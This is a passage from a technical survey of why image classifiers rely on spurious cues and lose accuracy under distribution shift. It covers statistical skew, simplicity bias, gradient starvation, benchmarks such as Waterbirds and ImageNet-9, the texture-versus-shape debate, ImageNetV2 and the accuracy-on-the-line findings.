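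$$L = 0.95\,e^{-(w_c+m)} + 0.05\,e^{-(w_c-m)}$$

Under gradient descent with very small steps, starting from zero weights, the two contributions change at the rates

$$\frac{dw_c}{dt} = e^{-w_c}\left(0.95e^{-m} + 0.05e^{m}\right), \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = 4e^{-w_c}\left(0.95e^{-m} - 0.05e^{m}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the step size times the number of steps. The factor of 4 is the square of the spurious feature's size. One factor of 2 comes from the gradient for $w_s$ and the other from $m = 2w_s$.

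At the start the brackets equal 1 and 0.9, so $m$ grows 3.6 times as fast as $w_c$, and minority examples get the wrong label. The growth of $m$ slows as $0.95e^{-m}$ approaches $0.05e^{m}$. These are equal at $m = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 1.47$, a limit that $m$ never crosses. Meanwhile $w_c$ keeps growing, and the minority examples get the correct label once it overtakes $m$. Dividing one rate by the other and integrating gives $\sinh(1.47 - m) = \sinh(1.47)\,e^{-4w_c}$. When $w_c$ catches up, $m$ is almost at its limit, so both are about 1.47 at that point, which comes at $t \approx 7.3$.

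| Training time $t$ | Core contribution $w_c$ | Spurious contribution $m$ | Minority margin | $m/w_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.14 | −0.69 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.71 | 1.47 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 3.80 | 1.47 | 2.33 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 4.61 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 6.91 | 0.18 |

With longer training, the model classifies the minority examples correctly, but the spurious contribution stays at 1.47. The ratio of the spurious contribution to the core contribution falls only because the core contribution grows logarithmically. Training a hundred times longer, from $t = 100$ to $t = 10{,}000$, roughly halves this ratio. Nagarajan and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that shrink like $1/\ln t$ for their class of tasks, with slower convergence for stronger correlations.

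The remaining weight matters if the spurious feature becomes larger after the shift. With a size of 10 and the wrong sign, the feature would contribute −7.36 to the margin. The classifier from $t = 1{,}000$ would then get every example wrong, and the one from $t = 10{,}000$ would get them all right.

The limit of $m$ depends only on $p$, but the early errors also depend on the feature's size. For a feature of size $B$, the factor of 4 becomes $B^2$, and the model misclassifies minority examples only if $B^2(2p-1) > 1$. With $B = 1$ and $p = 0.95$, the model never misclassifies them, even though $m$ still approaches 1.47.

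To isolate statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built balanced training sets in which every image appeared with every version of a planted cue. They then duplicated the images with the matching cue until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. Copies do not change the maximum-margin classifier, so this adds statistical skew without geometric skew. The networks trained with the copies were less robust to changes in the cue, for both digits and photographs. Even the network trained on the balanced set of photographs was not fully robust, and Nagarajan and colleagues suspect further causes specific to how neural networks learn.

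### Simplicity bias

In both mechanisms so far, the core feature was as easy to use as the spurious one, but in a photograph, an animal's shape is probably a more complicated function of the pixels than the colour of the ground is. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. If one class has the value −1 and the other +1, the boundary needs one piece. If one class has the value 0 and the other has either −1 or +1, it needs two.

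Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. One input is a one-cut feature, another is a two-cut feature, and the rest are noise. Either feature alone predicts the label perfectly. After a few steps of gradient descent, the network makes almost no test errors, but its weights on the one-cut input are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the two-cut input, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The weights on the two-cut input barely change from their random starting values. If −1 and +1 are equally common, this input averages zero in both classes, so it lacks the linear correlation with the label that would drive the early gradients.

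In this case the network mostly fails to learn the second feature in its hidden layer, whereas the earlier $2.9b + 2.2s$ network did represent the animal's shape.

The evidence for more complex networks is experimental. One experiment used synthetic data in which one simple feature and 249 complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the simple feature across examples reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features had no effect. In another experiment, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and the complex ones were always right. The networks still used only the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on ID test data. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and reached 100%. A bias towards simple features can therefore reduce accuracy even without a distribution shift.

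Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in images that joined a digit to a photo of a car or truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit. Shuffling tests show which features affect the predictions, but not whether hidden layers also encode the others. The idea that spurious features in natural data tend to be the simple ones is also only a hypothesis. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave the general definition of a feature that the earlier work lacked, and established simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

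### Gradient starvation

Learning a simple feature first can slow a network's later learning of the core feature, partly because the standard cross-entropy loss produces smaller gradients for examples that the network already classifies confidently. With two classes, an example's gradient is proportional to $1/(1+e^{\text{margin}})$, which is 0.5 for a margin of 0 and 0.018 for a margin of 4. Once a cow on grass has a margin of 4 because of the grass, the cow's shape affects the weights about 28 times less than at the start.

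Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation and described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first weakens the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in very wide, linearised networks trained on two classes with a penalty on large weights, when two features differ in strength and their learning is weakly coupled. The effect is present at the optimum, so longer training would not remove it in this model.

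They also tested an ordinary network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane. When a straight line could not separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, just enough for a straight line to separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and several standard changes to the training procedure did not restore the curved boundary.

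Pezeshki and colleagues also tried replacing the penalty on large weights with one on large outputs. In the linearised model, this stops learning one feature from interfering with learning another. They tested it on coloured digits whose colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training examples, depending on the environment, but in only 10% of the test examples. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale digits. Both networks trained on coloured digits scored 9.4% on blank images that contained only the reversed colour. The network with the new penalty had therefore still learned colour, but it did better on the test digits because it had also learned their shapes.

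That experiment is an imperfect test of starvation. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them correctly, and colour was the better predictor in training. The researchers also tuned the method using the test environment. A second experiment, on recognising blond hair in celebrity photos, avoids the first problem because the photos show the hair. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training data. The output penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. These results fit the starvation explanation, but penalising large outputs also makes a network less confident in general, and this version of the penalty had four settings to tune.

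### Larger models and minority groups

Making a network larger usually improves its average accuracy, even after it fits every training example. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the extra size can increase errors on minority groups (*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, 2020). In simulations and on two image datasets, the effect depended on how far the majority outnumbered the minority and on how clear the spurious signal was. In a linear model, they traced the effect to a bias towards solutions that memorise fewer examples.

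In the cow and camel example, a model large enough to fit every photo could learn either rule and memorise the exceptions. The background rule has only 50 exceptions, while the shape rule has 100. But memorising those 50 animals does little to help the model classify new animals on the wrong background. A smaller model that can't memorise the exceptions might have to use shape to reduce its errors on the minority group, particularly if training gives that group extra weight.

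Sagawa and colleagues also found that giving minority examples more weight failed in large models, while discarding part of the majority worked. The difference between the two skews may explain why. Weighting the groups equally sets $p = 0.5$ and so removes statistical skew, but like duplication it leaves the maximum-margin classifier unchanged. Discarding majority examples wastes data, but it can reduce both skews because it also removes some of the difficult examples that make the majority hard to fit.

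*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) points out that the earlier work showed the effect of model size only for training that reweights minority groups, and analyses ordinary training instead. It measures how closely a model's output still follows a label such as "boat" when the foreground changes but the background stays the same. For regularised linear regression, it proves a trade-off between this measure and test loss, so some reliance on the background can improve ID performance, as it does in the cow and camel photos. It then uses the linear analysis to study larger, non-linear models.

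### Underspecification

Two models can have the same ID accuracy and still perform differently after a shift. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In the statistical-skew example, the classifiers from $t = 1{,}000$ and $t = 10{,}000$ both score 100% on ID data, so a developer couldn't learn from their accuracy on such data that only the second handles the larger, reversed feature.

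Pezeshki and colleagues describe a network that learns from a chess book in which a red arrow marks every best move. The network can fit the book perfectly by learning chess or by following the arrows, but only learning chess works in new games. The book contains enough information to learn something about chess, but doing so doesn't lower the loss any further once the network can follow the arrows.

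When several solutions fit the training data, even training settings that seem unrelated to robustness can affect which one the network learns. Ye and colleagues note that large learning rates (larger steps in gradient descent) tend to favour simple patterns shared across examples, while small ones make it easier to learn complex patterns and memorise. They describe simplicity as a way of choosing between hypotheses that fit the data equally well. The experiment with the 95% feature shows a stronger preference for simplicity, because the networks settled on a simple feature even though the complex ones would have performed better on in-distribution test data.

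## Laboratory experiments with planted cues in images

Researchers make or alter images to find out which of several predictive cues a network uses. They break the link between one cue and the label in the test images and compare the results with a control.

### Colored MNIST

Pezeshki and colleagues tested their output penalty on Colored MNIST. To make this dataset, Arjovsky and colleagues took a standard set of handwritten digits, gave 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, flipped a quarter of the labels at random, and then coloured each digit red or green to go with the final label. In the test environment, the colour usually goes with the wrong label.

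Across the two training environments, colour alone predicts the label correctly 85% of the time on average, while a perfect reading of the digits does so 75% of the time. The odds of being right are therefore 5.7 to 1 for colour and only 3 to 1 for the digit, so the most accurate rule for the training data uses colour whenever the two disagree.

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
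| Rule based on colour | 85% | 10% |
| Rule based on the digit | 75% | 75% |
| Network trained on coloured digits | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Network trained on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The last two rows are averages over ten runs with a small network, which *Fishr* (2021) describes as having three fully connected layers. The grey digits are a control with the same shapes and the same noisy labels, so colour accounts for the 56-percentage-point difference on the test pictures.

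The network trained on coloured digits did not always follow colour. Its test accuracy of 17.1% is what it would get by following the digit in about one in nine of the test pictures where digit and colour disagree. Its training accuracy of 87.4% is higher than any rule based only on colour and digit could reach on average, so it had probably memorised some training examples.

Because colour predicts the label better than digit shape does in training, Colored MNIST is weak evidence that networks wrongly prefer spurious features. The dataset is more useful for testing whether a method can exploit the difference between the two training environments, as IRM tries to do.

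### Waterbirds

In Waterbirds, the core feature is the better predictor. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or lakes and the land backgrounds show forests. The label depends only on the species, and 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background in training. Together with the totals given earlier, this split implies the following group sizes:

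| Training group | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

In the test set, half the birds of each type are on land and half on water, which gives enough pictures to measure accuracy in the rare groups. When Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy, they weight each group by its share of the training set.

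The experiment started with a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, already trained to classify photographs in ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled images. After 300 passes through the Waterbirds training set, the network classified every training picture correctly. On test pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. If that group was also the smallest, its errors lowered the average by less than half a percentage point.

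The result depends heavily on how long training lasts and how strongly it penalises large weights:

| Ordinary training | Average test accuracy | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 passes, standard penalty | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| One pass | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |

If the worst group in the last row was waterbirds on land, the network recognised only 6.7% of them, but it must have recognised at least 77% of the waterbirds on water to reach an average of 93.8%. The birds come from the same species, so the background must explain most of the difference. Landbirds make up 77% of the training set, but a general tendency to answer "landbird" would not explain the gap, because the network would then have got nearly all waterbirds wrong on water too.

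The network relied on the background early in training and later improved on the minority pictures, which resembles the pattern that statistical skew produces in simple models. Memorisation also played a part, because the fully trained network classified every minority training picture correctly but misclassified 40% of the test pictures in its worst group.

Baselines differ between papers. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) lists a worst-group accuracy of 70.8% and an average accuracy of 91.6% for ordinary training of a ResNet-50 that was also pretrained on ImageNet. A difference of more than ten points between baselines can obscure the effect of a new training method, so comparisons are most reliable when both methods are tested in the same experiment.

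### ImageNet-9

Colored MNIST and Waterbirds both have a planted correlation in their training data. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) asked how much networks rely on the backgrounds of ordinary photographs. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, and made altered versions of the 450 test photos in each class. Mixed-Same puts each object on a background from another photo of its own class, while Mixed-Rand uses a background from a randomly chosen class. A background-only version covers the object with copies of a strip of the surrounding scene.

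They tested networks that had trained on all of ImageNet and others that had trained only on photos from the nine classes. These are the results for a ResNet-50:

| Test photos | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Mixed-Same minus Mixed-Rand | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

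Mixed-Same is the control for damage from cutting and pasting. The ImageNet-trained network is 19.9 points less accurate on Mixed-Rand than on unaltered photos, but it already loses 13.9 of those points on Mixed-Same, where the background still suits the class. Only the remaining 6.0 points, the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, measure the effect of a background from the wrong class. Across all the networks tested, this gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes.

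It isn't clear why training on ImageNet reduces the gap. Telling its 1,000 classes apart may require more attention to the object. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training networks on the same photos with either 9 or 144 classes, and the finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points. Using more photos of the same classes made almost no difference.

Networks trained on pictures without the objects reached about 40% to 50% accuracy, where guessing would give 11%. Some of this accuracy may come from the size of the covered area, which is a clue to the missing object. A network trained on objects against black backgrounds, which could not have learned anything about scenery, still scored about 23% on background-only pictures.

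Changing the training photos tests cause more directly. Xiao and colleagues trained one network on unaltered photos and another on Mixed-Rand photos, where the background carries no information about the label. The Mixed-Rand network was 17.3 points more accurate on Mixed-Rand test photos, and 22.3 points more accurate when each test photo's background came from a particular wrong class. It scored only about 15% on backgrounds alone, and it was less accurate than the other network on unaltered photos.

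Two of their more striking figures need careful interpretation. For 87.5% of the objects, they could find a background that made the network answer with the background's class, but this figure describes the worst background in a search, not a typical one. They also estimate that for about 35% of the photos, networks need the background to classify the photo correctly. That estimate counts every photo that the network got right when unaltered and wrong on a random background. It has no Mixed-Same control, so it probably includes some errors caused by the pasting.

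Removing the background does not avoid this problem, because an object on plain black is also unlike anything in the training data. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) therefore puts each cut-out object on black, on white and on random noise with a fixed mix of coarse and fine detail, so that a result does not depend on a single artificial background.

As ImageNet accuracy increased across networks, accuracy on backgrounds alone also rose, but accuracy on the mixed photos rose faster, and the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand tended to shrink. A more accurate network can therefore use the background as evidence and still be less easily misled by it.

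### Texture against shape

Cues inside the object can also conflict. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine the shape of one class with the texture of a second. A well-known picture from this line of work has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Standard networks label it an elephant, while people mostly go by shape. The experiment popularized the idea that convolutional networks, which build their features from small patches of the picture, are biased towards texture.

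*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) criticises how that experiment measured the bias. The repainted pictures often contain recognisable parts of the texture's class as well as its surface patterns. Style transfer also fills the background with the texture, while the shape appears only once, which gives texture an advantage in a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture. The human participants answered by clicking on outline icons of the classes, which may have pushed them towards shape.

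Their own experiment removes one cue at a time. They took 50 ImageNet photos from each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, and made four altered versions:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the photo into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape as well, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
- To reduce texture, they smoothed fine detail with a filter that preserves most edges.
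- To remove colour, they converted the photo to greyscale.

Twenty people saw each photo for a fifth of a second and chose a name for it from a written list. The networks classified the same photos. The table gives accuracy on the altered photos as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
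| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP (trained with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy on images with weakened texture but only 28% on images with scrambled local shapes. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. With a modern training procedure, the same architecture kept 62% on the scrambled images, so training accounts for much of the weakness. Architecture may still matter, since EfficientNet kept only 24% on those images despite modern training.

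The comparison between shape and texture is less even than it looks from these numbers. Burgert and colleagues measured what each alteration does to a photo. On their scales, the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture. A network might therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle simply because the shuffle removes more of the cue it targets. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that none of the alterations removes a cue completely and that some may introduce artefacts.

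### Why the two designs can disagree

A conflict experiment measures which of two cues a network follows when they indicate different answers. A suppression experiment removes one cue and tests whether the remaining cues are enough. The same network can appear texture-biased in a conflict experiment and more dependent on shape in a suppression experiment.

Suppose a network adds up points for each animal. Fur gives 3 points each to "cat" and "dog", elephant skin gives 3 points to "elephant", and a cat's shape gives 2 points to "cat".

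| Picture | Cat | Dog | Elephant | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 5 | 3 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat shape with elephant skin | 2 | 0 | 3 | Elephant |
| Cat with texture removed | 2 | 0 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat with shape removed | 3 | 3 | 0 | Cat or dog |

When shape and texture conflict, the network follows texture because texture adds more points to the score. But removing texture from an ordinary cat image doesn't impair recognition, while removing shape leaves the network unable to distinguish between two furry animals. The conflict result predicts how the network behaves when a familiar texture appears on the wrong object, and the suppression result predicts how it behaves when a cue becomes hard to see, as in a blurred photo.

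The dispute is also partly about terminology. A patch of elephant skin contains short edges and folds, which one researcher may call texture and another local shape. The two sides are closer on global shape. The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle, which fits the claim by Geirhos and colleagues that standard networks largely ignore an object's overall shape. But people kept 97%, so doing well on shuffled images does not by itself distinguish networks from humans.

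It is also uncertain how much a bias towards shape or texture matters for robustness. Burgert and colleagues cite Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), who found that neither bias reliably predicted how well networks generalise.

### Models trained on images and text

CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, had the profile most like that of the human participants. It kept 76% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, as people did, and 95% when texture was reduced. Burgert and colleagues suggest that captions direct training towards the meaning of a picture and away from low-level patterns. They also cite evidence from Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) that vision-language models use shape in a more human-like way.

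The experiment can't establish that captions are the cause. CLIP also differs from the other networks in its training data and procedure, and DeiT, a transformer trained without captions, came close at 73%. The pretrained networks that Burgert and colleagues downloaded may also have been trained on alterations similar to shuffled patches. CLIP dates from 2021 and only had to choose among 16 categories, so it is unclear how far the result applies to current assistants that answer open questions about pictures.

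### Availability and predictiveness

How much a network uses a cue depends on how often the cue goes with the label (its predictiveness) and how easily the network can extract it (its availability). Burgert and colleagues similarly point out that when cues in an image conflict, a network can follow one cue because it is more prominent rather than because it better predicts the class.

Colored MNIST cannot separate these explanations, since colour is both easier to extract than the digit and more predictive. Waterbirds comes closer because the species determines the label completely, while the background matches it only 95% of the time. After one pass through the data, the network still mostly followed the background. Availability is a plausible reason, because a forest and an ocean differ over most of the picture. In the synthetic data of Shah and colleagues, networks likewise relied on the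 simple feature over more predictive ones.

In the model of statistical skew, early errors on the minority occur when $B^2(2p-1) > 1$. This condition makes the trade-off exact if the feature's size $B$ stands for availability and $p$ for predictiveness. A feature that matches 95% of the examples causes these errors if its size is above 1.05, and one that matches 60% causes them if its size is above 2.24. A weak correlation can therefore do as much early harm as a strong one if its feature is about twice as large.

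Training can change how available a cue is. Burgert and colleagues report that Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) traced texture bias mainly to the training objective and to alterations of the training images, such as blurring, and less to the architecture. A blurred photo has little fine texture left to learn from. Burgert and colleagues also cite Hermann and Lampinen (2020), among others, for evidence that a network's deeper layers contain shape information that the network does not consistently use to classify. If so, a network can fail a conflict test without having lost the knowledge it needed. Researchers can check for this by retraining only the last layer.

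Which cues are most predictive depends on the data. Burgert and colleagues repeated their experiment with ResNet-50 networks trained on five datasets from each of three fields. Networks for everyday photos depended most on local shape. Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the medical datasets, which makes sense for images of stained tissue and skin. Networks for satellite and aerial images depended most on texture, probably because fields and residential areas are easier to recognise by their surface patterns than by their outlines. Training every network to favour shape could therefore stop medical networks from using a cue that doctors want them to use.

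### From planted cues to ordinary data

These experiments can show that a cue causes a network's errors, because the researchers manipulated it, but they can't show how common such cues are outside the laboratory. Sagawa and colleagues chose to match the background to the type of bird in 95% of the Waterbirds training images. Arjovsky and colleagues chose how strongly colour would follow the label in training, and they reversed that relation in the test images.

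Experiments with planted cues can also make the problem look easier to manage than it is. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the validation set, which developers use to compare training settings, and they note that choosing settings would probably be harder with a skewed set. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, kept a strong planted correlation in the validation data as well, which left too few minority examples to choose settings reliably.

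ImageNet-9 is better evidence about ordinary photographs, since nobody planted the link between objects and backgrounds in the training data, but it covers only nine classes from one collection. Sagawa and colleagues also tested two datasets whose correlations they had not created. On celebrity photos, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, close to the baseline Pezeshki and colleagues found on the same dataset. On sentence pairs where negation often accompanies contradiction, a language model's accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group. Large failures on minority groups can therefore occur without artificial pictures. But Sagawa and colleagues chose these datasets because they already knew of or suspected a spurious correlation, so the results are little guide to how often an ordinary dataset contains one.

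## Benchmarks that measure accuracy on naturally shifted images

Researchers measure how much accuracy networks lose on ordinary pictures by collecting new test sets from another source, place or time, usually without altering the pictures.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure that had produced ImageNet's test photos about a decade earlier. They collected candidate photos from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period. At least ten crowd workers looked at each photo and selected it if it showed the intended class. The share of workers who select a photo is its selection frequency. For the new test set, ImageNetV2, the researchers chose 10,000 photos whose selection frequencies matched those of the original photos in each class, and removed wrong labels by hand.

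All the tested models did worse on the new photos. The models below are from 2018 or earlier, so their scores are outdated, but this drop in accuracy has shaped much of the later research.

| Model | Original photos | New photos | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
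| Fisher vectors (not a neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

Chance can't explain the drops, because sampling error on 10,000 photos is at most about one point. Each extra point on the original set brought about 1.1 points on the new one. Developers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the original photos, but if this had caused overfitting to the test set, later models should have gained less on the new photos than on the old ones. Overfitting could still have caused an equal loss for all models, but Recht and colleagues consider a difference between the photos themselves more likely.

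They tested this by drawing two more sets from the same candidates:

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photos, yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between them. ImageNetV2 is surprisingly much harder than the original set, whose average selection frequency was 0.71. Measurement noise may partly explain this. If eight of ten workers select a photo, it may be a clear photo that two workers missed or a less clear one that happened to be selected often. When many candidates are unclear, matching on the measured frequency will include photos that are harder than they seem.

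The new photos do not seem harder for people. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which humans were about equally accurate on both sets.

In *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) looked for the hard images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and in three newer test sets with the same classes. They scored each picture by how uncertain a group of networks was about it on average, which requires no labels. Accuracy was 83% on the original test pictures and between 57% and 71% on the newer sets. Most of the drop came from pictures with high uncertainty scores, which were more common in the newer sets and often lacked clear features of their class, such as visible wings on a plane. Some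 errors on low-uncertainty pictures came from backgrounds that usually go with another class, such as the sea behind a plane, which is more typical of ships.

### Larger shifts

Other test sets depart further from the training data. The last three below belong to WILDS, a collection of shifts taken from real applications.

| Test set | What differs from training |
|---|---|
| ObjectNet | Objects photographed in a variety of scenes; 113 classes overlap with ImageNet |
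| ImageNet-A | Web photos that a ResNet-50 misclassified |
| ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch | Artistic renditions and drawings instead of photos |
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, simulated weather and other corruptions added to ImageNet photos |
| FMoW-WILDS | Satellite images from later years, scored on the worst region |
| iWildCam-WILDS | Wildlife photos from new camera locations |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | Tissue samples from a new hospital |

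ImageNet-A results need careful interpretation because the dataset consists of images selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. A ResNet-50 therefore scores close to zero by construction, and networks with similar weaknesses are partly disadvantaged too. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet stayed near chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level, ImageNet-A accuracy rose steeply with ImageNet accuracy.

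More recent models do much better, though still worse than people. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, put human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. They tested several families of image-text models zero-shot, meaning the models chose between class names without training on labelled examples for the task. SigLIP2, a successor to CLIP, did best in nearly all their tests. Versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist adversarial attacks scored 34.17%, below ordinary CLIP.

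ImageNet-C alters images artificially, but developers often use it as a substitute for natural shifts. Current general-purpose image models are still sensitive to such alterations. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine of them to pictures and measured how much the representations changed in CLIP and in DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million unlabelled images. The changes were often large, and blurring pictures as if through rough glass reduced a zero-shot classifier's ImageNet accuracy by 9.4%. Transformers were consistently more stable than convolutional networks of similar size.

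Across 204 ImageNet models, Taori and colleagues found at most a weak relation between robustness to such alterations and robustness to natural shifts. Alterations can still help predict which images a model will misclassify. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took pictures that a network classified correctly and ranked them by its average confidence in the right answer after artificial corruption. They then tested the network on photographs of these pictures, shown on a screen or printed. Under mild conditions, the fifth of the pictures with the lowest confidence contained 67% of the failures on screens and 45% of those on prints, compared with 58% and 36% when they ranked pictures by confidence before corruption.

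### Accuracy on the line

The regular pattern in the ImageNetV2 scores turns out to be common. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their ID and OOD accuracies. They put both on the probit scale, $\Phi^{-1}$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The scale turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. On this scale, the models lie close to a straight line:

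$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{OOD}) \approx u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{ID}) + v$$

The line relating models' accuracy on the original distribution to their accuracy on the shifted one accounts for 99.6% of the variation in ImageNetV2 accuracy across 219 models and 98.4% of the variation on FMoW-WILDS across 162 models. On CIFAR-10 and its variants, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods fall on the same line as deep networks. Training longer, adding data of the same kind or changing the settings moves a model along the line but not off it.

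The bound on OOD error from Ben-David and colleagues would allow accuracies to scatter widely, so the line needs some other explanation. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model, which they present as an illustration and not as the true cause. Each image has a difficulty $\tau$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each network has a skill $s$. The network is right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. Averaging over the images gives

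$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

On the probit scale, accuracy is therefore a linear function of skill for each test set. Eliminating $s$ gives a line that relates the two accuracies, with

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{ID}^2+1}{\sigma_{OOD}^2+1}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_{ID}-\mu_{OOD}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{OOD}^2+1}}$$

If only the average difficulty changes, $u = 1$ and all networks lose the same amount on this scale. The five models in the ImageNetV2 table lose close to the same amount: 0.36, 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 and 0.32, from top to bottom.

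This explanation assumes that a single number describes a network's skill on both test sets, which would not be true of networks that rely on different features. In the cow and camel photos, the background rule is more accurate than the shape rule only until the backgrounds are reversed. Networks that differed mainly in how much they used the background would produce a line that slopes down.

The linear relation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution accuracy is weaker in some cases. On Camelyon17-WILDS, networks with about 95% ID accuracy ranged from 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. Altering the training images reduced this spread but did not remove it. On iWildCam-WILDS, the linear relation accounts for 88.1% of the variation among networks pretrained on ImageNet but only 53.6% among networks trained from scratch. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened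 the relation.

### Effective robustness

Where there is a line, a network can be more accurate on shifted data simply because it is more accurate in general. Taori and colleagues therefore measure how far a network lies above the trend. If $\beta(x)$ is the OOD accuracy that ordinary models with ID accuracy $x$ tend to reach, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{OOD}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{ID}(f))$$

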